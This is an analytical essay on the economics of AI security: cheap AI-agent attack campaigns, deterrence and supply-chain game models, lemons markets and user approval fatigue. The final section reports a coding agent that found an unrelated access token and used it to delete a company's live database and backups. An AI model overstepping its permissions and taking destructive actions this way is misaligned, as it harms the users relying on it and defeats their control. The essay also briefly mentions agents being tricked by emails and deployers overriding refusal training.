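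### What attacks cost in autumn 2026

One criminal group seems to have paid amounts close to those two figures. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found more than 20 control panels that attackers had left open on the web. The attackers were using Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) attributes 14 of the panels, with over 1,100 attack projects, to one Chinese-speaking group.

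The group started on 25 September and tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks, according to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. The group broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. The agents typically took about 23 hours for a successful break-in, with almost no human attention. Fagerland estimated that the AI use cost roughly $5,000, or $50 per success. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), he also estimated that the average job cost about $5, including failures, and that the success rate averaged around 10% across groups whose jobs differed.

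The $50 is an unconfirmed estimate, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*. It excludes the operator's time, the servers, and the cost of turning access into money. The group's income is unknown. Reuters could not establish how much data the attackers took, and one victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, told Reuters that the affected site held only product support information. The attackers also left their own control panels unsecured, so they may not be typical. But the case shows that someone can now try to break into a thousand businesses for a few thousand dollars, much less than it would cost to pay people for 23 hours of work on each success.

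The group still chose its targets. Its instructions described a list of online shops in four countries with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, so the smallest shops were still not worth attacking, at least to this group. Someone or something had already checked that each shop could take an order. Fagerland judged that the group wanted lasting access to payment systems for later use.

The NCSC's statement of 24 November gives a wider view, though it contains no count of attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the tools give a typical attacker no new abilities. If attacks rose anyway, the most likely explanation is that attacking got cheaper, and the agency does report lower costs. Some of the rise could also come from defenders getting better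 at recognising AI-driven attacks.

The NCSC had expected something like this in 2025, when it forecast that AI would bring more break-ins of familiar kinds, rather than new kinds, up to 2027. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, a firm's vulnerability *v* may be unchanged from two years ago, while *L*, which includes the chance that anyone attacks, has gone up. The increase is probably largest for firms that attackers used to have little interest in, and many of them set their security budgets when that was still true.

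### The price of deterrence

A defender can try to make the attacker's net payoff negative. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out what that takes for a firm that runs an AI system.

A firm could find and fix every weakness if the set of possible attacks stayed the same, testers always had some chance of finding each one, and repairs worked and lasted. Fixing causes instead of single cases would help a great deal. If testers draw at random from 1,000 weaknesses and repair only the one they find, they need about 7,500 draws on average to finish. If the weaknesses fall into ten equal families and each repair covers a whole family, they need about 29. But AI systems accept ever longer inputs and gain new tools, and both add possible attacks. Even if the firm eventually fixes each weakness, one may be open at any given moment, so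 the firm has to make searching for it unprofitable for attackers.

In their game the firm moves first and commits to two speeds. The discovery rate *m* is how fast it finds and fixes weaknesses before anyone uses them. The repair rate *μ* is how fast it throws an attacker out after a break-in. The attacker sees both and then chooses how much effort *a* to put into searching, at a cost of *c_A* per unit. Each unit of effort finds weaknesses at rate *r*, so the attacker beats the firm to a weakness with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*). A successful attacker earns *v* per unit of time until the repair, which takes 1/*μ* on average. The attacker's expected profit is

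- (*v*/*μ*) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *c_A* × *a*

The first bit of effort is the most productive, and it brings in *vr*/(*mμ*) per unit. If that is no more than *c_A*, no amount of effort pays. The *deterrence threshold*, the level of defence at which an attacker's best choice is not to attack, is therefore

- *mμ* = *vr*/*c_A*

Let *v* = 10, *r* = 1 and *c_A* = 1, so that the threshold is 10. The firm can reach it with a discovery rate of 10 and a repair rate of 1, or with 5 and 2. Suppose the repair rate is stuck at 1. The attacker then responds to the discovery rate like this:

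| Discovery rate *m* | Attacker's effort | Probability of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 68% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 29% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

The firm can always deter the attacker if it spends enough, but that may not be its best choice. Let *L* now stand for the firm's loss per unit of time that an attacker is inside, and *κ* for the cost of raising the discovery rate by one. Near the threshold, one more unit of discovery saves the firm *Lc_A*/(2*vr*), so it goes all the way only if

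- *κ* ≤ *Lc_A*/(2*vr*)

With *L* = 100, the limit is 5. Suppose *κ* is 6 and the firm starts from a discovery rate of 1. Deterrence would cost 54, well below the 68 the firm expects to lose if it does nothing. But the firm does slightly better by stopping at a discovery rate of 6.9 and accepting a one-in-six chance of a break-in, for a total cost of 52.

If the firm bears only a fifth of the loss, the limit falls from 5 to 1. At a unit cost of 4, a firm that bears the whole loss pays 36 and nobody attacks it. A firm that bears a fifth of the loss buys nothing, and the total expected loss is 68, most of which falls on other people.

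If the cost of attacking also falls tenfold, to 0.1, the limit drops to 0.1 and the threshold rises from 10 to 100. At a unit cost of 4, deterrence would cost 396, but a break-in does only 100 of damage on average. Even a firm that bore the whole loss would give up on deterrence. Making firms pay for the harm they cause is a good remedy for the earlier problem, but it can't make deterrence worth buying when attacks are this cheap.

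If AI also cuts the cost of defence, *κ*, tenfold, a firm that bears the whole loss can deter the attacker for about 40, almost what it paid before. This is one reason it matters whether defenders get new models early. In this model, deterrence depends on the ratio of the two sides' costs, so falling costs for attackers hurt defenders only if defenders' own costs fall more slowly.

The limit on *κ* assumes that the firm cannot change its repair rate. If it can, deterrence is also worthwhile when repair is cheap enough, even if discovery is expensive. In the first version of the example, repair is cheap enough if raising the repair rate by one costs at most 0.5. This limit depends on the square of the threshold, so it falls a hundredfold, to 0.005, when attacks become ten times cheaper.

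Faster repair can be worth paying for even when it deters nobody. In the case with cheap attacks and a firm that bears the whole loss, if repair costs 4 per unit, the same as discovery, the firm does best to spend nothing more on discovery and raise its repair rate from 1 to 4.7. Attackers still get in 78% of the time, but they don't stay long, and the total cost falls from 90 to about 31. Majumdar and Chavan's calculations, which also use made-up numbers, show the same pattern. At the lowest attack cost they try, all the extra money goes to repair.

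This result assumes that losses grow with time, which is often false. An attacker who copies a customer database in an hour already has the data, and a quick repair doesn't get it back. The model is a better fit for the group that Fagerland watched, because access meant to last is worth nothing to a criminal who loses it before using it.

The model also has only one attacker. When a threat is diffuse because it has many possible sources, a firm that wants to deter every attacker has to reach the threshold of the one with the highest *vr*/*c_A*, who may be far more motivated or better equipped than the rest. Spending that deters nine attackers in ten will reduce the number of attacks, but not to the zero in the last row of the table.

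### Defences that attract more effort

In the table above, the attacker works harder when the discovery rate rises from 1 to 2.5, because the prize is still worth having and winning the race takes more effort. Effort peaks when the discovery rate is a quarter of the level that deters the attacker, and then falls. The probability of a break-in keeps falling as the discovery rate rises, so better discovery never makes the firm less safe.

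*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) gives a different reason why defence can attract effort from attackers. An attacker who invests in AI gets stronger attacks and also gets better at evading the particular defences in use. The second benefit depends on there being defences to evade, so the more defences are deployed, the more the attacker can gain by making them less effective.

If an attack on an undefended system succeeds half the time before either side invests in AI, Bono's formula for the probability of a breach reduces to

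- *q* = *h*/(*h* + 1 + *δd*)

where *h* is the strength of the attack, *d* is the amount of defence, and *δ* is how well each unit of defence works. Suppose an investment by the attacker raises *h* from 1 to 2 and lowers *δ* from 1 to 0.5.

| Amount of defence *d* | Breach probability before the attacker invests | After | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 4 | 17% | 40% | 23 points |
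| 19 | 5% | 16% | 11 points |

If the investment costs the attacker as much as 20 points are worth, it is worthwhile only against the firm in the middle, because the undefended firm is already easy to attack and the best-defended one would still be hard. Bono finds more generally that the attacker's best level of investment first rises and then falls as defence increases, unless attackers can wear defences down so fast that both sides end up spending heavily.

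The firm in the middle is still better off than the undefended one, with a 40% chance of a breach rather than 50%. But if it tests its defences before attackers have adapted to them, it will measure a 17% chance and think it has more than twice the protection it does. A threshold calculated from such a test would be too low, in Majumdar and Chavan's model or any other.

Bono thinks the idea that defence provokes attackers into using AI is mostly out of date, because AI tools are now so cheap that attackers use them against everyone. The idea probably still applies to investments that remain expensive, such as weeks of preparation for an attack on one company.

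### Moving the attack to someone else

An attacker who gives up on one firm may attack another. Suppose a burglar will rob one of two shops and take 10. An alarm costs 3, and the burglar prefers a shop without one. If neither shop has an alarm, each has an even chance of being robbed and expects to lose 5. If one shop buys an alarm, it pays 3 and its neighbour loses 10. If both buy alarms, each again has an even chance of being robbed, and its expected cost, including the alarm, is 8.

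Each shop is better off with an alarm whatever the other does, so both buy one. They each pay 8 instead of 5, and the alarms prevent no burglaries. Economists call this *displacement*. It makes firms spend too much on security, whereas most problems with shared losses make them spend too little.

Bono argues that AI defences protect a firm partly by diverting attackers to other targets, since attackers choose the target with the highest expected return. He therefore expects firms to overspend on their own protection and underspend on shared detection, which helps everyone. He makes clear that the model only suggests this, and he does not derive it for a market with many defenders. He also points out that some attackers won't switch targets. A state that wants to get into a particular power company will change its tactics and keep trying.

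Protection that attackers can't see also protects people who don't have it. In 1998 the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt published a study of Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car so that police can find it after a theft. Thieves could not tell which cars had one, so each Lojack made every car riskier to steal. Car theft fell sharply where Lojack became common, and other crime did not change much. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas an extra Lojack was worth about fifteen times what it cost society. The buyer got less than a tenth of the benefit, so people bought too few.

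Hiding which cars have Lojack is consistent with the finding in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* that secrecy about how a system works is generally bad for security. Thieves could know exactly how Lojack worked, as long as they didn't know which cars had it. They did need to know it existed, because a hidden device that no thief had heard of would not have deterred anyone. A company can similarly use decoy accounts that no honest user would ever open, and say publicly that it has them.

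It is less clear that hidden protection would deter attackers who use AI agents. A thief who steals a car with hidden protection may go to prison, but a criminal in another country who runs into a decoy loses little more than the $5 the attempt cost. To deter such attackers, a hidden defence has to take away something they value, such as their accounts with an AI provider or access they have already gained elsewhere.

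When attacks are cheap, a firm's defences also divert fewer of them to other firms. The burglar in the example can rob only one shop, so the shops compete not to be chosen. Fagerland's group tried more than 1,200 targets. A target that kept the group's agents out did not send them to the others, because the group was going to try those anyway. A firm's visible defences against this kind of attack therefore do its neighbours little harm, and there is less reason to worry that firms will overspend on them.

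Displacement should persist where the attacker is short of something that AI hasn't made easier to get. Someone who has broken into 100 companies may have time to exploit only ten of them, and will start with the easiest and richest. A small firm that has relied on looking like more trouble than its neighbour may still escape exploitation, even though the attacker has already broken into its systems.

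## How developers and deployers divide safety work between them

Most AI products have at least two firms behind them, whereas in Majumdar and Chavan's model one firm finds and repairs all the weaknesses in an AI system. When a travel agency puts a chatbot on its website, the model's developer has already done safety work that helps all of the developer's customers. The agency can then test the chatbot, filter its answers and train it further on questions about bookings. Each firm benefits from the other's work and would rather not pay for it, so the product's safety depends partly on how the two firms share its revenue.

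### Who supplies whom

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations. They call one organisation *upstream* of another if it supplies something the other's AI work depends on, such as chips, data or a model. Developers are downstream of chip makers and upstream of deployers, and many companies have several roles. The search started from 36 large model companies, so the map covers small deployers less well. It also leaves out private deals, which often determine what each firm earns from safety work.

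Quality controls are harder to enforce when several firms share responsibility for a product, according to *AI Supply Chains* (2025). Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, found signs of this in 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents, such as Zapier's and Salesforce's, generally offered optional safeguards and left customers to set them up. For 25 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, but that leaves deployers with little information for deciding how much safety work to add. In the two models below, the deployer knows exactly what the developer has done.

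### How a minimum standard can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a game between one developer and one deployer. A regulator first announces any minimum standards. The firms then agree on the developer's share of the revenue, *δ*. The developer brings the model to a safety level *β0*, and the deployer raises it to a final level *β1*. Customers pay more for a safer product, so the revenue is *rβ1*. The payoffs are

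- developer: *U_G* = *δrβ1* − *c0β0*²
- deployer: *U_D* = (1 − *δ*)*rβ1* − *c1*(*β1* − *β0*)²

where *c0* and *c1* set the cost of each firm's work. Because of the squares, each extra bit of safety costs more than the one before. Either firm can also walk away, which leaves both with nothing.

The deployer moves last, earning (1 − *δ*)*r* from each unit of safety it adds and stopping when the next unit would cost more than that. It therefore adds (1 − *δ*)*r*/(2*c1*), regardless of how much safety the developer has contributed. The developer can predict this, and its own best contribution is *δr*/(2*c0*).

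Let *r* = 2, *c0* = *c1* = 1 and *δ* = 0.5. These values are invented, as are those in the worked examples below. Each firm then contributes 0.5, the product's safety is 1.0, and each firm's payoff is 0.75.

Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.8 and holds only the deployer responsible. The product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8, because the developer can stop its safety work and leave the deployer to meet the requirement alone. Going from 0 to 0.8 costs the deployer 0.64 of its 0.8 in revenue, and it stays in business because the remaining 0.16 is better than nothing. The developer's revenue falls from 1.0 to 0.8, but it saves the 0.25 it was spending on safety, so its payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.8.

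Without the standard, the developer would lose by stopping, because the deployer would still add only 0.5. The standard forces the deployer to do more, so the developer gains by stopping. In this example, any standard between 0.75 and 1.0 lowers safety. Below 0.75, the developer would lose too much revenue by stopping.

Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists for every fixed split that gives both firms some of the revenue. The range is wider when the developer's share is larger.

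The fall from 1.0 to 0.8 depends on keeping *δ* at 0.5. In the full game, the firms agree on the split after the regulator announces the standard, so they can plan for it. If the developer gets slightly less than 40% of the revenue, it no longer gains by stopping. Safety stays at 1.0, and the firms' joint payoff is about 1.48 instead of 0.96. If the firms choose the split that maximizes their joint payoff, only standards between about 0.88 and 1.0 still lower safety. They choose it this way in the example that Laufer and colleagues use to prove that a standard can backfire, and safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. The damage is probably larger where firms can't easily change the split, for instance under a long contract.

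### Standards for both firms

This table compares several standards, with *δ* at 0.5 again.

| Minimum standard | Developer contributes | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for the deployer | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 for the deployer | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 for the developer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
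| 0.6 for the developer, 1.2 for the deployer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1.0 for the developer, 2.0 for the deployer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A strict standard for the deployer alone raises safety, but the developer contributes just enough to keep the deployer in the deal and takes all the profit. A standard for the developer alone also raises safety, at the developer's expense.

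Both firms can earn more under standards that apply to both than they would with no regulation. Each firm's safety work also raises the other's revenue, so both gain if both do more. They can't rely on a promise to do so, because once the developer has done its extra work, the deployer earns most by adding its usual 0.5. Standards make the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split, some small increase in what both firms must do leaves both better off. They suggest this may be why some companies call for regulation.

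In the example, the benefit to the firms is largest in the last row of the table and is gone by the time the standards reach 1.5 and 3.0.

Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 versions of a game in which the firms choose performance as well as safety. Safety again fell when the standard was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the deployer. In separate examples where the standard applied only to the deployer, the developer spent all its money on performance and left safety to the deployer.

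### Deployers that compete with one another

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a developer that supplies several competing deployers. The developer does its safety work first. Each deployer then bargains with it over a fee, adds its own safety work, and chooses how much to sell. The deployers are in *Cournot competition*, which means that prices fall as the total quantity they choose to sell rises. A deployer with lower costs sells more, and its rivals sell less.

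Customers in this model don't pay extra for safety. The deployers want it because accidents, such as a travel chatbot giving bad legal advice, damage their reputations or lead to penalties. For each unit sold, accidents cost the deployer

- *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

where *k* is the deployer's safety work, *n* is the developer's, *b* sets the scale of the cost, and *β* is now an exponent. The count for *n* starts at 1, which stands for a model with no extra safety work. Tsoy points out that Gordon and Loeb used the same formula for the risk of a break-in. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general training data is less useful for a particular product than the deployer's own. The deployer's best choice is

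- *k*\* = max(0, *k_m* − *n*^*ρ*), where *k_m* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

Here *λ* is the price of a unit of the deployer's safety work, and *A* is the profit a deployer loses when its cost per unit sold rises by one.

The deployer has a target, *k_m*, and adds whatever the developer's work leaves short of it. If the target is 10 and the developer's work counts for 4, the deployer adds 6. If the developer's work counts for 7, the deployer adds 3. The developer can save deployers money by doing more, but it makes their products safer only if its own work counts for more than 10.

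Deployers set this target higher than is best for their industry as a whole. When a deployer reduces its accident costs, part of its gain is sales taken from rivals, and it ignores their loss. The shops that bought burglar alarms had the same problem. Suppose ten deployers have a target of 10 and sell fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), with *β* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.5. Industry profit would be highest at a target of only 3.8. If customers' gains from lower prices also count, the best target is 8.5.

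More competition does not always make products safer. When a deployer has more rivals, it sells less and gains less from reducing the cost of accidents, so it lowers its safety target.

### Why the developer does too little

The developer pays for its safety work once, and every deployer saves money as a result. But the developer has already spent the money when it negotiates fees with deployers, so it can't threaten to withhold the work, and it gets only part of their savings. The deployers would be willing to pay for more safety work if they acted together, but each negotiates alone.

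Suppose the developer gets half the gains in each negotiation, and a unit of safety work costs any firm 1. Once the developer has done *n* units, one more saves the ten deployers a total of 5/√*n*. For the eleven firms as a group, more work is worthwhile until *n* = 25. The developer gets only half of the saving, so it stops at *n* = 6.25 if it charges a *subscription*, which here means the cost of running the model plus a fixed fee. It does even less if it charges per *token*, a small piece of text that developers count to measure use.

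| | Developer spends | Each deployer spends | All firms spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per token | 1.7 | 8.4 | 85.3 |
| Subscription | 5.3 | 7.5 | 80.3 |
| Cheapest for all the firms | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The products are equally safe in all three rows because the deployers always bring the total to 10. The developer's underspending wastes money, because ten firms each do work that the developer could have done once for all of them.

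A per-token fee raises the deployer's cost per sale, so the deployer sells less and loses customers to its rivals. In this example, each dollar the developer collects this way costs the deployer about $1.52. A fixed subscription fee doesn't affect how much the deployer sells, so each dollar the developer collects costs the deployer only that dollar. The developer can therefore collect more of the value of its safety work through a subscription, which gives it a reason to do more of that work.

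Subscriptions make the products safer than fees per token do only when the developer does all the safety work. With 100 deployers that each have a target of 10, the developer does all of it because its work benefits so many deployers. The safety level is 13.6 with subscriptions and 11.5 with fees per token.

### Why the models disagree about backfiring

In Tsoy's model, a weak standard for deployers does no harm. It has no effect if it is below their target, and if it is above, they do more safety work and the developer does no less than before. Tsoy attributes the different result in Laufer and colleagues' paper to its assumption that costs rise with the square of the work, and to the fact that it doesn't model competition and bargaining directly.

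In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer and deployer bargain over shares of revenue before the developer does its safety work, so a developer that leaves the work to the deployer doesn't pay for any of it. In Tsoy's model, they bargain after the developer has done its work, over what the deployer has left after paying for its own safety work. A developer that does less therefore raises the deployer's costs and receives a lower fee.

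The backfiring disappears if the firms bargain as in Tsoy's model, even with Laufer and colleagues' costs, which rise with the square of the work, *r* = 2 and only one deployer. The developer does its work first and then gets half the deployer's profit as a fixed fee. The deployer keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds, so it adds 1.0. The developer contributes 0.5, bringing the product's safety to 1.5. A standard for the deployer below 1.5 doesn't change these contributions. A higher standard makes the developer contribute more, because its work then saves the deployer more.

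The disagreement also depends on assumptions about costs. With Tsoy's costs, deployers work towards the same safety target with or without a standard, so a standard below that target gives the developer no new opportunity to cut back. Even if the firms fixed their revenue shares in advance, a weak standard could lower safety only where the developer had been doing all the safety work. Competition among deployers changes their target but probably has little to do with the disagreement.

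Contracts would be the most useful evidence. If deployers pay less for a model that needs more safety work, Tsoy's account of bargaining is closer to the truth. A large bank may negotiate such a discount while a small firm pays the list price, so each account could be right about different deployers.

It would also help to know whether deployers cut back their own testing and filtering when they switch to a safer model, which would support Tsoy, or do as much as before, which would support Laufer and colleagues.

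A new standard for deployers could provide a more direct test. The European Union's AI Act includes rules for high-risk AI systems, many of which deployers build. The EU has delayed these rules for many systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for one large group start on 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Researchers could compare developers' safety work before and after that date. But developers of general-purpose models already have obligations under the Act that limit how far they could cut back, so even if their safety work didn't change, a standard for deployers alone might still backfire elsewhere.

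### What the models leave out

Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts profits and customers' gains from buying the products, but not the harm that accidents do to customers. Including this harm, as he does in an appendix, can reverse the finding that deployers spend too much. In the example with ten deployers, they spend too much only if customers' uncompensated losses are less than about two fifths of what accidents cost the deployers. Uncompensated losses could easily exceed that share when harm is diffuse, because diffuse harm seldom leads to claims.

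Tsoy finds an effect in the other direction when safety work can't prevent some accidents. Safety work lowers a deployer's costs, so the deployer sells more, and the extra sales lead to more of those accidents. Neither his model nor Laufer and colleagues' includes harm to third parties.

Tsoy also assumes that a deployer's safety work helps only that deployer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes instead that one deployer's checking produces tools, precedents and knowledge that others can use, so deployers free ride and do too little of it. Both assumptions could hold for different kinds of safety work. Training a chatbot on one agency's booking rules helps only that agency, but a good method for catching false legal advice could help all agencies.

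Tsoy's analysis covers smaller errors that become steadily rarer as the firms collect more training data, and it explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Laufer and colleagues' game has no rare disasters either, since revenue rises in step with safety. Both models assume that every firm obeys the rules, and neither includes rivalry between developers.

### Where to put the standard

In both models, a strict enough standard for deployers makes products safer, but the results differ for developer standards. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a binding standard for the developer makes the final product safer. In Tsoy's, it mostly saves deployers money because they reduce their own safety work to match, unless the standard is so high that the developer's work alone exceeds the deployers' safety target. In both models, an excessive standard can make firms abandon the product.

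A regulator who doesn't know which model is closer to the truth can combine a standard for deployers with a modest one for developers. In the first example, requiring the developer to contribute 0.23 is enough to keep the deployer standard from backfiring, because the developer gains by stopping completely but not by cutting back to 0.23. The developer already contributes 0.5, so the requirement doesn't require it to do more. In Tsoy's model, a developer standard this modest does no harm.

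In the two models a deployer can only make a product safer, but in practice it can also undo the developer's work, which is another reason to regulate both. A developer's model can pass every test and still end up in an unsafe product. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a developer that trains its model to refuse requests for advice on getting chemical weapons. A deployer could override that training. A deployer can also weaken a model's safety features by accident through *fine-tuning*, which is further training for a particular use. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), this can happen even when the training data is harmless.

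Williams and colleagues nevertheless want regulators to start with developers, because deployers are many and varied, and may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks they create. They would require developers to reduce the risks from later changes, such as by restricting which changes customers can make. They would add rules for deployers only where deployers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

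This is harder to do with an open model, which anyone can download and change. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its rules. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how the legal definition of "open-source" affects what developers release and how much fine-tuning deployers do. A developer that avoids a safety standard by releasing its model openly may also give up control over what deployers do to the model's safeguards.

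## Why users buy and run AI systems they cannot judge to be secure

Laufer et al. and Tsoy both assume that a deployer knows exactly how much safety work the developer has done. Most people who buy AI products know far less. A company choosing between two AI agents can compare prices and try both on its own tasks, but a short trial won't show whether a stranger's email could trick one of them into sending out the company's customer list.

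### Why buyers won't pay for security they can't see

The economist George Akerlof analysed this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Anderson and Moore's *Information Security Economics* retells his argument with 100 cars for sale in a town. Half are good cars worth $2,000, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which. A price of $1,500 looks fair, but nobody will sell a good car for that, so only lemons are left and the price falls to about $1,000.

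The same can happen with AI agents. Suppose a secure agent costs 70 to supply and is worth 100 to a buyer, while an insecure one costs 30 and is worth 40. (The numbers in this and later worked examples are invented unless a source is named.) A third of the agents on sale are secure, but buyers can't tell which, so all sell at one price. The average agent is worth 60, so that is the most a buyer will pay. Sellers would lose 10 on each secure agent at that price, so they stop offering them. Buyers then expect only insecure agents, and the price falls to 40 or less. No one sells secure agents, even though every buyer would have paid 70 for one they knew was secure.

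If more than half the agents were secure, the average agent would be worth more than 70 and the secure ones could stay on the market. But AI companies, unlike people selling used cars, choose the quality of what they sell. When all agents sell at the same price, any company can save 40 per agent by skipping the security work, so even a market that starts out mostly secure can become mostly insecure.

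Markets work better when buyers can find out after a purchase how secure the product is. Many customers pay for AI by the month and can cancel after a scandal. A large bank can also hire people to attack an agent before it signs a contract. Small buyers have to rely on public information, but Staufer and colleagues found that most companies that make agents publish little about their safety tests.

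Anderson and Moore point out that the market for security can be even worse than a market for lemons, because the seller may not know how secure its product is either. Such a seller has little reason to pay to find out, since buyers wouldn't reward a good result.

Better information, which disclosure rules are meant to provide, solves only part of the problem. In the example, the insecure agent is worth 60 less than the secure one because of the losses it is likely to cause. If the buyer bears only 20 of those losses and other people bear the other 40, the secure agent is worth only 20 more to the buyer. It costs 40 more to supply, so even a perfectly informed buyer chooses the insecure one.

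### When a seal of approval attracts the wrong sellers

Buyers who can't judge security can rely on someone who checks products and certifies the good ones. A seal helps them only if trustworthy sellers are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on about half a million websites. His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised, which ran automated checks for junk mail, harmful downloads and similar problems. Among sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one.

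TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' own statements and on complaints from users. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Certified sites paid its fees, so it lost income whenever it rejected an applicant. The seal probably did little for a well-known honest site, but it gave a dubious site a cheap way to look respectable.

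TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's findings when they first circulated. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. Both statements could be true and the seal could still mislead people, if applicants were worse than average to begin with. A better defence is that the seal mainly covered how sites handled personal information, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But Edelman thinks users took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general.

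BBBOnLine's stricter seal looked better, with only 3 of the 287 sites that held it (about 1%) untrustworthy. With so few sites, the difference could be due to chance, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms the estimate was in the opposite direction. BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because few sites had joined. Edelman's data are therefore much better evidence that lax seals attract bad sellers than that strict seals work.

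Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the seller usually pays a commercial laboratory to do the evaluation, and Anderson and Moore report that sellers shop around for the easiest one. In an earlier American scheme, government staff did the evaluations at public expense, which prevented shopping around but took so long that approved products were often out of date. Slow evaluation would be an even bigger problem for AI agents, because a developer can replace the model inside one overnight.

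### When ignoring security advice makes sense

Users also decide how carefully to run what they have bought, and security experts often complain that they are lazy. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are usually being sensible. (This was two years before his paper with Florêncio.) Advice takes effort every day, while the attack it prevents hits few people. If *Δp* is the amount by which the advice lowers the yearly chance of harm, and *H* is the harm, following it makes sense only if

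- yearly cost of the effort < *Δp* × *H*

In one of Herley's examples, an attack hits 1% of users each year, and each victim loses ten hours. Even advice that prevented the attack completely would be worth at most one second of each user's time per day.

He made the same calculation for phishing, in which criminals lure people to fake websites to steal their passwords. He put American losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. That is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. If all of them spent a minute a day checking web addresses, the time, valued at twice the minimum wage, would be worth $15.9 billion a year. Banks also refunded most victims, so a typical user stood to gain even less than 33 cents a year from checking.

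Herley's 33 cents includes only the losses that remained when some people were already careful. Losses would have risen if those people had stopped being careful. The figure is therefore an upper limit on what additional care could save, and doesn't show that existing care was worthless.

His argument also applies to AI agents that ask for approval before they act. If an agent asks 50 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to read properly, reading them all takes about 35 hours over 250 working days, which costs around $1,700 at $50 an hour. If careful reading lowers the yearly chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, and an accident would cost the user $20,000, the expected benefit is $200 a year, so the user is better off clicking "approve" without reading.

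But an agent with access to accounts and files can also harm other people. If the same accident would cost the user's customers another $480,000, careful reading is worth $5,000 to the user and customers combined, about three times what it costs. Clicking through is still the user's best choice, even though it leaves the group as a whole worse off. Herley's users mostly risked their own money or their bank's, so the argument is a better defense of them than of a company that runs an agent on its customers' records.

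The argument also applies mainly to effort that people have to repeat. If the user in the example could prevent the same accident by spending two hours limiting what the agent can access, that would cost $100 and save the user $200, so it would be worthwhile even for someone who didn't care about the customers.

Users of agents may also have more to lose than Herley's bank customers, because nobody routinely refunds a company whose own agent deletes its files. Cyber insurance may not cover the loss either, since policies are usually written on the assumption that an intruder caused it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

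### Two failures that turned on permissions

In April 2026 PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental firms, gave a routine job in a test environment to Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, a kind of digital key, and found one in an unrelated file. With that token it took nine seconds to delete the volume, which also held the company's live data and its backups.

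PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to add and remove web domains. Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* reports him saying he had no idea it could also delete data, and would never have stored it there if he had known. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote that the request came with a valid token, so Railway's system handled it like any other.

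PocketOS was down for 30 hours (Computing, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*) and had to help its customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and calendars (LatestLY, *AI Goes Rogue!*, 2026). Railway later recovered the data, so the lasting damage was probably small.

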